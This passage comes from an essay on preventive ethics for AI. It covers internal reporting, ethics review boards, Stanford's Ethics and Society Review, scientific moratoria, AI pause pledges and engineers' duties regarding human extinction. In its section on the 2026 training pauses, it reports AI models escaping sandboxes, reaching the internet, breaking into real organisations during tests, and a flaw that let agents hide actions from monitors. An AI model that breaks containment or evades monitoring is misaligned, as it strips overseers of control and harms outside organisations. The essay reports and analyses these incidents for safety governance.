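Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly 2 million internal reports from about 1,000 American public companies. Over the following three years, companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. This suggests that frequent reporting is usually a good sign, and that a company should worry if reports drop off after a controversial dismissal.

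The study does not prove that the reports prevented anything. Well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The effectiveness of internal reporting also depends on who receives the report. Boisjoly warned his managers six months before the launch and again the night before, but they were themselves under pressure to keep to the schedule. An AI company could reduce this problem by sending safety reports to someone outside the project who has the power to stop it.

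Lawsuits and settlements mostly measure harms that happen often, such as fraud, discrimination and workplace injuries. A company could have an excellent record on all of these and still run a project with a small chance of catastrophe, because that risk would not appear in its legal costs until the catastrophe happened.

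## Ethics review and voluntary moratoria in research

Employees usually report dangers after work has begun, whereas medical researchers need permission before they start. In the United States, they get it from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at a university or hospital that can refuse to approve a study. But these boards protect the people being studied, and much AI research doesn't involve human subjects.

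### What an ethics board may consider

Most American federal agencies that fund research on people follow a shared regulation called the Common Rule. The current version, HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a review board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Researchers send the board their plan and the consent form for participants. Boards exempt some low-risk studies, let one experienced member approve others, and discuss the rest at a meeting.

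To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have reduced the risks to participants as far as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. It also checks that the researchers will choose participants fairly and obtain informed consent. It can demand changes, refuse the study, or halt it later if something goes wrong. The university's management cannot overrule a refusal.

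Under the same regulation, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes this clause as the main obstacle to reviewing harm to society. The exclusion exists partly because Congress and the health department created the system in response to the Tuskegee study and similar abuses, in which the victims were the people studied.

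There is also a good argument for the clause. A board that could weigh effects on society might block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the possible consequences of the results. Nearly every finding can be used to do harm, so the board would have a reason to refuse almost any study.

The line between participants and everyone else is less clear in practice. A person in a vaccine trial may infect a partner who never agreed to take part. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards consider such bystanders when the risk to them is more than minimal. It suggested judging the risk by its probability, size and foreseeability, and by how directly the study would cause it. The advice covers only living people and only studies that already have human subjects.

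An AI project may have no human subjects, and review boards such as Stanford's treat research on an algorithm as outside their responsibility. A university team may therefore be able to train a chatbot without consulting its board, but have to consult it before interviewing twenty people about the chatbot. The Common Rule also generally does not apply to research that a company funds itself.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

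In 2020 a group of Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review, a second review to cover what the ethics board leaves out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked in its first year. The review has leverage because the university's AI institute does not release a grant until the applicants have been through it.

1. Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design follows them.
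2. The institute judges scientific merit and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each one, one from a related field and one from a different one. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants never see, and writes comments.
4. The panel discusses the proposals that caused most concern and decides which applicants must reply.
5. The exchange goes on until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, advises against funding. The institute has the final say.

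The organisers added the part about principles and design after early applicants listed risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

A proposal to measure stress at work is an example of what the panel could achieve. The applicants mentioned oppressive employers and promised to take privacy seriously, but did not explain how. When the panel asked, they described how they would protect their own data, but did not address what an employer might do with a finished product. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer who buys the technology can still ignore the papers.

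The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six of the large projects and ten of the small ones to respond. Three went through more than one round, and the panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk the applicants had missed.

In a survey that covered 23 of the small projects, 58 per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37 per cent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if it was compulsory. Interviews with 16 grantees gave more detail about this influence. Four could name something concrete they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer was thinking of making privacy the main research question. Six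 more grantees expected the review to affect their projects later, and five saw no effect. The remaining grantee had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

None of this shows that the review prevented harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not know what the researchers had thought or done about ethics beforehand, and had no similar projects without a review for comparison. A few interviewees had applied partly because the review existed, so they probably favoured it more than most researchers would. The sample was also small. Stanford gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the share who felt the review had an influence, and this interval accounts only for sampling error. Even a reliable count of changed designs would not show whether the original designs would have hurt anyone.

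The institute could get closer to an answer with a randomized experiment. Every applicant would write a statement, but only half, chosen by lot, would also face the panel. Outside experts who did not know which applicants had faced the panel would then judge the final designs and, some years later, how people had used the results. With about 40 proposals a year, the experiment would be slow, and it could never measure an effect on rare disasters.

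In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. The most common risks were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). The submission lists four other risks, including loss of privacy and mistakes by users, but not loss of control over a system. It gives no figures on how much harm the review prevented.

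The panel may have left out human extinction mainly because of the projects it reviewed. Many were tools for doctors or teachers, and discussing extinction in a review of a lesson planner would waste time. The average grant was about $420,000, so these reviews are weak evidence of how the same academics would handle the largest training run at a leading AI company.

One project came closer to a serious hazard. A team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the form helped its members realise, before they had built anything, that the same program could help someone design poisons. They consulted officials, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. Stanford's reviewers then began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

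Conference reviewers assess ethics near the end of a project, when the system a paper describes usually already exists, so rejecting the paper does not remove the system. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS made several acceptances conditional on ethical grounds and rejected one paper, and that ICLR, another leading conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. Earlier studies had not examined whether such reviews changed the research.

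Funders and journals can influence academics, who need grants and publications, but not a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results secret. If no law stops such a company, any restraint has to come from its researchers and their managers.

### Five attempts at restraint

Scientists have several times tried to stop a line of research by agreement, usually through a moratorium, which is a temporary halt.

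In early 1939 physicists had just learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb could follow. He asked colleagues in America and Europe not to publish such results. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in March and April. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper from Paris, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

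In 1974, when biologists had just learned to splice DNA from different species, eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. More dangerous experiments required stronger laboratory barriers and bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. The feared diseases never appeared, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The episode is therefore better evidence that scientists can hold back than that holding back averted a disaster.

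The influenza researchers paused later in the process, after they had obtained the results that caused a public outcry. In 2011 teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, after the outcry, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which they extended to a year. Journals published both studies during the pause.

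Formal oversight followed but has not been stable. A 2024 US policy on dangerous pathogens also recommended voluntary review of computer models that directly enable someone to design such a pathogen. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that a presidential order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the policy, and that no new version had appeared when the paper was written.

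In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and had broad public support. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval. A court later sent him to prison for three years. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public.

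The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Most molecules of living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems, which recognise molecules by their shape. In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once considered making such an organism a long-term goal, but changed their minds after analysing the risk. They thought the capability was at least a decade away.

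| Attempt | Who had to agree | Who could defect | What they would give up | How others could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few physics teams in America and Europe | Any one of them | Credit for a major discovery | By reading the journals |
| Spliced DNA, 1974–75 | Every laboratory with the technique | Any of them, or a government in secret | Some experiments, for about seven months | Papers, grants and talk among colleagues |
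| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | The leading flu laboratories | Other laboratories with the virus | A year of follow-up work | Papers, grants and the small number of secure laboratories |
| Edited babies, to 2018 | Every fertility clinic and embryologist | Anyone with a clinic's help and gene-editing tools | Fame, but little medical benefit, since other methods protect babies from HIV | Hardly at all until he announced it |
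| Mirror life, since 2024 | Synthetic biologists and their funders, eventually everywhere | Nobody yet; later, a well-equipped laboratory | A scientific ambition, though useful mirror molecules remain allowed | Grants, papers and orders for unusual components |

The warning about mirror life has so far led mostly to more warnings. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that nearly everyone in the field agrees with the title's claim, but that preventing such organisms is proving difficult. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a second-hand account in Russian from kz24.news, lists a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, a RAND strategy in July for ensuring that nobody ever makes such a cell, and a conference in Singapore in September. None of these is binding. The same account reports that British science advisers pointed out that a mirror bacterium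 that evades immunity might also be bad at infecting ordinary cells.

### When restraint held

Physicists succeeded in 1940 where Szilard had failed a year earlier. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged for the country's journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones for the rest of the war. The researchers were still few and largely the same people, but German armies were now overrunning western Europe, so the danger no longer looked remote. Scientists whose papers the committee held could also expect credit later, and rivals could not easily publish first because the editors were taking part. Having few participants had not been enough in 1939; they also needed to believe in the danger and to lose little by waiting.

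Berg's group met those conditions in 1974. The halt was short, it covered only certain experiments, and a planned meeting would decide how the work could resume. Most molecular biologists also depended on public grants and on the good opinion of a fairly small circle. Postponing an experiment was a much smaller sacrifice than losing a discovery to someone else, because they could still do the experiment later.

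He Jiankui had less to fear from funders because he had found his own money, and secrecy protected him from others who might have punished him. He seems to have expected admiration, and a norm enforced only after researchers announce their work will not deter someone who expects praise for it. His forged approval also shows that an ethics board can do little about a researcher who never consults it.

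The H5N1 researchers kept their promise to pause, but the pause began after the first altered viruses already existed. Researchers can therefore honor a moratorium that starts too late to prevent a hazard. The timing is far better for mirror life because nobody can yet make a mirror cell, but this also means the agreement won't really be tested until someone can.

Restraint therefore seems to have held where few people could do the work, they agreed that it was dangerous, they lost little by waiting, and someone who controlled funding or publication could notice a breach. This conclusion rests on a handful of famous cases in which several conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The record is also biased towards cases where restraint held, because a secret breach may never be discovered. At about the time of Berg's moratorium, the Soviet government was setting up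 a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. Western governments learned its full scale only when scientists defected around 1990.

### The 2023 call for an AI pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including leading AI researchers. No leading company announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

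Only a few companies could train such systems, which made a pause easier to arrange, but the other conditions were unfavourable. The heads of those companies had to agree, and almost none of the signatories had a training run to stop. Researchers disagreed about whether there was a serious danger at all. A company that paused for six months could lose customers and staff to a rival, which put it closer to Joliot-Curie's position than to Berg's. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing company, xAI, that July.

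Compliance would also have been hard to verify. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, OpenAI may have done much of what the letter asked without changing its plans. An outsider could not have distinguished a company that was holding back from one that was busy with other work or training in secret. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not what its computers are doing.

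### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop voluntarily. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. This promise was fully preventive because inadequate safeguards were enough to trigger a pause, even if no accident had happened.

Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

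There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most powerful systems, and the public may be worse off. A company that is four months ahead and needs three months to build a safeguard can pause to build it and still be a month ahead. If it is only two months ahead, the same pause leaves it a month behind.

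If every company would pause only when it had a significant lead over all the others, at most one would ever pause. None would when the leaders are level, which is also when they are under the most pressure to skip tests. Companies could avoid this by promising to stop if their rivals stop too, but each would need a way to check on the others. An unconditional pledge at least gives rivals and governments something to rely on when they decide whether to hold back themselves. Anthropic's unconditional pledge lasted less than three years, and the company could remove it without anyone else's consent.

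### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later both companies did stop some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company acted after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

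Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

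Each company decided to pause on its own, whereas Berg's moratorium required agreement among rivals. An eleven-day pause delays a company little, even in a close race, and a company whose agents have just escaped has its own reasons to stop, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The pauses show that a leading company can halt training quickly when it wants to, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for six months while a competitor caught up.

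Outsiders had little means of checking. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That 22-day delay was twice as long as the pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses that they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

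All three pauses were responses to incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face had already harmed an outside company before the first pause began. But the September pause was also partly preventive, because OpenAI used it to look for faults that had not yet caused an accident, and found some. It resembles secondary prevention in hospitals, which starts from an early sign of trouble.

Secondary prevention depends on early signs of a problem. OpenAI noticed its model's limited internet access while it could still shut down the run. A system that can hide its actions from monitors might give no such sign, and a company that pauses only after an incident would then continue training.

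A company could also commit to pausing when its shutdown drill fails, when untested models accumulate faster than its staff can examine them, or when outside evaluators find a way around the monitoring. It would have to publish the trigger beforehand and let those evaluators see enough of its computing records to confirm the pause and the restart. Under such a rule, a monitoring gap like the one METR and Redwood found would be grounds for a pause even if no agent had exploited it.

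## Whether professional duties extend to human extinction

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their training in 2026. Whether an engineer at either company would have had a professional duty to insist on a pause depends partly on whom engineers are obliged to protect. Engineering codes put the safety of "the public" first but seldom define the term, and the people who wrote them were mostly thinking of bridges, boilers and factories.

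### Who belongs to "the public"

Professional duties extend fairly easily to everyone alive. An aircraft designer owes the same care to passengers of every nationality, and the ACM, in its code, calls all people stakeholders in computing. Michael Davis, the philosopher who bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity, defines the public as people whose lack of information, skill or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to the power that engineers exercise for an employer. By that definition, the crew of Challenger belonged to the public, because nobody had told them about the danger from the seals. Nearly everyone on earth, including people who have never used a computer, also belongs to the public in relation to a company that trains advanced AI.

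The codes are vaguer about later generations, but in practice engineers already protect people not yet born. If a dam collapses after 80 years because of a careless design, most of the victims will have been born after the engineer signed the plans, but that would not excuse the engineer. American safety rules for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain limit radiation doses for a million years.

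The people who will live below a dam in 80 years will exist whether or not its engineer is careful. Extinction is different because it would prevent later people from existing at all. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that someone who never exists is not wronged by never existing, while other philosophers think the loss of all those lives would be the worst thing about extinction. A paramountcy clause can therefore fairly easily cover everyone who is or will be alive, but extending it to people who might never exist requires a moral theory that many engineers would reject.

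### Going extinct and being extinct

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) applies to AI the philosopher Émile Torres's distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that such an extinction would be bad at least because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause. On an *equivalence view*, nothing else about it is bad. On a *further-loss view*, Being Extinct is bad too, because it would mean the end of science, of moral responsibility, or of the happy lives that would have followed. Hans Jonas, who wanted the bad prognosis to carry more weight than the good one, held a view of this kind. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though many reject any means of achieving this that would kill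 people or make them suffer.

A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of the 8 billion people alive would leave 80 million survivors. On an equivalence view, killing the survivors too would make the catastrophe about 1 per cent worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought killing them would be far worse than killing the first 99 per cent, because it would destroy humanity's whole future. Longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, have estimated that the universe could one day hold at least 10^58 people.

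Torres holds an equivalence view and is sceptical that AI will cause extinction. A critic of longtermism can therefore still accept most of the duties an AI engineer might have.

| Possible duty | Are the deaths of living people enough to justify it? |
|---|---|
| Test whether an AI system resists shutdown, and report a failure | Yes |
| Refuse to approve a training run that may well kill everyone | Yes |
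| Contain a hazard that will harm nobody for 200 years | No, but it is enough to count people who will be born anyway |
| Treat a catastrophe that kills everyone as far worse than one that kills 99 per cent | No, this needs a further-loss view |
| Discourage people from freely choosing childlessness if humanity would otherwise die out | No, this needs a further-loss view |
| Accept more expected deaths now to make extinction slightly less likely | No, this needs a further-loss view |

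Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which an engineer would consider serious. Counting future generations makes more difference when a precaution would also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would postpone cures that could have saved 1 per cent of them, or 600,000 people. Someone who counts only people alive today would accept the delay if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 600,000 in 8 billion, or about one in 13,000. Someone who also counts 8 trillion possible descendants would accept it for a reduction of about one in 13 million.

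Between those two figures, the right decision depends on a philosophical dispute that professional bodies are unlikely to settle. A profession can hardly discipline a member for taking the wrong side in it, so its mandatory rules would be better based on the deaths of people who are alive now or will be in the future.

### Whether due care covers small or unknown risks

English courts have considered how small a risk a careful person may ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In a later case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney harbour, where it caught fire. The oil was hard to ignite, so the risk was slight. But the judges held that the ship's engineer should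 have recognised it, and that a reasonable person would not neglect even a small risk if stopping it was easy and cost nothing.

The two cases suggest that a low probability of harm excuses someone from taking a precaution only if they also have a good reason not to take it. Advanced AI could do much more harm than a harbour fire, so the reason for omitting a precaution would have to be much better. Inconvenience would not justify skipping a shutdown drill, for example. Halting development altogether would be such a large sacrifice that whether the risk requires it depends on thresholds nobody can calculate with confidence.

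An engineer who cannot estimate a risk cannot take precautions in proportion to it, but she can investigate it and tell decision-makers that she does not know how likely the harm is. She also cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since Norbert Wiener had warned of it by 1960 and a harm can be foreseeable without being likely.

### What is required and what is only praiseworthy

Harris counts protests against a disputed harm as supererogatory preventive acts, and experts will probably dispute the danger of extinction until it is too late. But like the engineer who doubted the footbridge, a professional working on AI still has a duty to investigate and speak up, and only further protest is optional. Due care requires her to run the agreed safety tests, record her doubts, tell a superior and refuse to sign a statement she believes is false, however unlikely she thinks a catastrophe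 is. If her colleagues reasonably disagree with her, her profession cannot demand that she resign, campaign in public or give up a fortune in shares, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do.

The line between duty and heroism can move as evidence of a risk emerges. If an agent disables its monitoring during a test, nobody can dispute that the monitoring failed, and an engineer who ignores the failure is neglecting a duty. A profession can also demand more of its members collectively than of any one of them. It would be unreasonable to require a single engineer to spend her evenings writing a safety standard for AI agents, but professional societies could share the work among thousands of members.

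### Florman's objection

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer and essayist, argued in 1978 that engineers have neither the training nor the mandate to put humanity's welfare first. Studying structures and circuits gives them no special insight into what is good for people, and nobody has elected them to set society's goals. He also thought that legitimate businesses and public bodies were entitled to expert engineering, much as a defendant is entitled to a lawyer, so an engineer would sometimes work for causes she did not believe in.

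This is a strong objection to asking engineers to promote "welfare" in general. Whether a new motorway will make a region happier is a political question, and an engineer's opinion on it should count for no more than anyone else's. Safety is different, because people who disagree about almost everything else want bridges to stay up. Preventing human extinction is closer to safety than to welfare, since on nearly every moral view it would be bad for AI to kill everyone.

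Florman's point about training still has some force, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how likely humanity is to lose control of it. However, the engineer may be one of very few people who know that the last shutdown drill failed. Her training gives her good reason to disclose such facts to people who can use them, but less reason to expect the public to accept her overall forecast.

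The argument from mandate also applies to both sides. If engineers have no authority to decide on humanity's behalf that a project is too dangerous, they and their managers have no authority to decide that it is safe enough. Florman's defenders could answer that a company has a mandate of sorts when legislators allow its work. That answer is convincing for a motorway that a parliament has debated, but much less so for a training run whose dangers legislators have never heard about. Reporting those dangers to a regulator leaves the decision to elected officials, and may be the only way to bring it to them.

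### Doctors who campaigned and lawyers without clients

The American Medical Association's *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted its August 2025 issue to extinction and health care. In the issue's editorial, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, Kellis (2025) asks whether clinicians have special obligations to ensure humanity's survival and whether these would conflict with traditional medical ethics. They could well conflict, because a doctor's first duty is to her current patients. On an equivalence view, she can keep treating them and oppose anything that would kill them. A strong further-loss view might require her to give up clinical work for pandemic prevention, even if some of her patients suffered as a result.

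Medicine has a precedent in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which argued that doctors have a duty to prevent global catastrophe and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Kellis credits its campaign with helping to halt the arms race, although the change of leadership in Moscow makes the campaign's effect hard to isolate. The campaign also suggests a reply to Florman, because the doctors' central argument was medical and did not require expertise on missiles. They argued that the hospitals left after a nuclear war could treat only a fraction of the burned and injured, so the only effective response was to prevent the war.

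In 1970 the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter used the word "bioethics" for a science of survival that would combine biology, ecology and ethics, but a narrower version focused on clinics and research became dominant. Since 2022 the World Medical Association has asked doctors, in its code, to practise sustainably for the sake of present and future generations. Kellis, a medical student, wants to establish a specialty called "extinction medicine". He also warns that some work on existential risk perpetuates inequality and eugenic ideas, which he thinks health care should oppose.

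Some lawyers have already made preventing human extinction their career. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 people in this movement and observed one of its organisations, the Legal Priorities Project. Because there is "no time travel", as one interviewee put it, future generations cannot instruct their lawyers, complain about them or replace them, as clients normally can.

The lawyers try to compensate with what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", a formal process for choosing the goals and strategies with the greatest expected impact while limiting cognitive bias. Their culture also encourages people to admit uncertainty and to dissent. These practices may well improve their reasoning, but they give future people no say. That matters less when a lawyer is trying to keep everyone alive, since she can be fairly sure her unborn clients would approve, than when she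 claims to know what kind of society they would want.

These lawyers chose their work, and no bar association would discipline a divorce lawyer for ignoring existential risk. Bliss's study is therefore evidence that preventing extinction can be part of a profession's work, but not that its members have a duty to take part.

### The complaint that extinction crowds out present harms

Professionals who spend time on extinction have less time for other problems. Jecker and colleagues, who are bioethicists, accept that existential risk deserves serious attention, but they argue that it makes such good headlines that people neglect other problems, such as biased software, false information, threats to privacy and the displacement of human artists. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also complain that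 the debate leaves out other threats to human survival and the benefits of AI, such as new antibiotics.

Jecker and colleagues also distrust some of the people who warn of extinction, because AI companies profit from the technology whose dangers their leaders describe, and because longtermists might sacrifice the interests of people alive now to those of people in the distant future. They prefer to build solidarity among living people, and point to African traditions that treat past, present and future generations as one community. On that view, an engineer could have duties to her descendants that don't depend on counting 10^58 hypothetical lives.

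Part of the argument by Jecker and colleagues assumes that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats, so halting AI while doing little about the others would be inconsistent. They give no estimates of these probabilities. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Bliss reports, puts the existential risk over the next century at one in 10 for AI and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, though these figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If governments are neglecting nuclear war, they could also correct the inconsistency by doing more about it.

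PhilArchive lists several published replies. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, extends the criticism, arguing that longtermists let uncertain benefits to countless future people outweigh concrete harms today, often to their own advantage. Leonard Fleck agrees that existential risk is a distraction and considers injustices caused by AI in health care more urgent. Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng object that existential risk gets plenty of attention but not a matching share of resources. They would use that attention to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity*, call for a "multigenerational bioethics".

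The motives of people who warn about extinction do not determine whether they are right. Self-interest also explains some warnings better than others. A chief executive may gain from making a product sound powerful, but it is harder to see what ordinary employees gained from signing a letter asking their own industry to slow down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the alarm.

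### Whether displacement happens

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes a feud between the AI ethics research community, which mostly studies bias, privacy and other effects of existing systems, and the AI safety community, which mostly studies existential risk. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, though he had expected them from both sides.

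He compares two models of how the fields affect each other. In the first, they share a fixed pool of attention and money, so whatever one gains, the other loses. In the second, alarm about extinction might make people more interested in the effects of AI generally and enlarge the pool. For example, a regulator with a fixed staff that assigns ten inspectors to catastrophic risks has ten fewer to examine hiring software. But if the alarm persuades parliament to pay for 30 new inspectors, both teams can grow.

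Evidence about public opinion favours the second model, or at least counts against the first. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already worried them much more. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics.

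Extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. When the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. This is a problem for Bao and Zeng's plan to use extinction to draw people in.

Researchers do not seem preoccupied with extinction either. In a survey reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of AI researchers named it as their greatest worry. That figure counts only people who ranked it first, so many of the others may still consider it serious. The 2020 NeurIPS impact statements likewise discussed bias far more than loss of control. If anything, present harms drew attention away from extinction in these settings.

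But headlines and surveys are weak evidence of how institutions divide their budgets and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Häggström also cites a study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. GPT-4 came out at about the same time, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the warnings. A better test would follow individual funders and regulators, and compare those that took up existential risk early with similar ones that took it up later or not at all.

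### One field or two

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want to end the division between research on catastrophic harms and research on ordinary ones. They propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a machine that escapes human control. The label influences who gets funding, who reviews whose papers and whom politicians invite to give advice. They think people should judge each project on its merits, whichever kind of harm it addresses.

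Researchers in a common field would still have to choose between projects, and a harm that nobody can reverse may deserve priority over one that a court can put right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow such judgements on the merits. Their proposal is more useful for countering the habit of treating present harms as irrelevant to human survival. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI-generated misinformation about vaccines would make an engineered pandemic harder to contain.

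The two kinds of work can also share tools. A record that an AI system cannot alter helps both an applicant who suspects discrimination and an investigator studying how an agent escaped. Incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers also serve both kinds of work. Other tasks compete for researchers' time, since someone who spends a year trying to discover what aims a model has acquired cannot spend it checking whether a hospital's software misdiagnoses women.

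## Whether preventive ethics can reduce existential risk from AI

Engineers could all accept a duty to help prevent human extinction, act on it, and still make no difference. The argument that preventive ethics would make extinction by AI less likely has five premises:

1. People can foresee the dangers of advanced AI well enough to act on them.
2. Identifiable people make the decisions that matter.
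3. Ethical instruments, such as codes, reviews and protected dissent, change those decisions.
4. Competitors do not undo the change.
5. The effort does not displace stronger measures, above all law.

Each premise can be partly true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people foresee half of the danger, that 80 per cent of that depends on decisions by identifiable people, that ethics improves one in ten of those decisions, and that half of the improvements survive competition. Ethics would then remove 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, of the risk. If the chance of extinction was 1 per cent, this would lower it by 0.02 percentage points and prevent 1.6 million deaths in expectation, a very good return on an inexpensive effort.

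If preventive ethics displaces law, the lost risk reduction has to be subtracted from its benefit, not multiplied by it. If the same effort delayed a law that would have removed 5 per cent of the risk, the public would end up worse off. Critics who doubt foresight or codes can therefore show at most that preventive ethics is nearly useless, while critics who think it delays law are claiming that it does harm.

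### Acting on a danger that nobody can date

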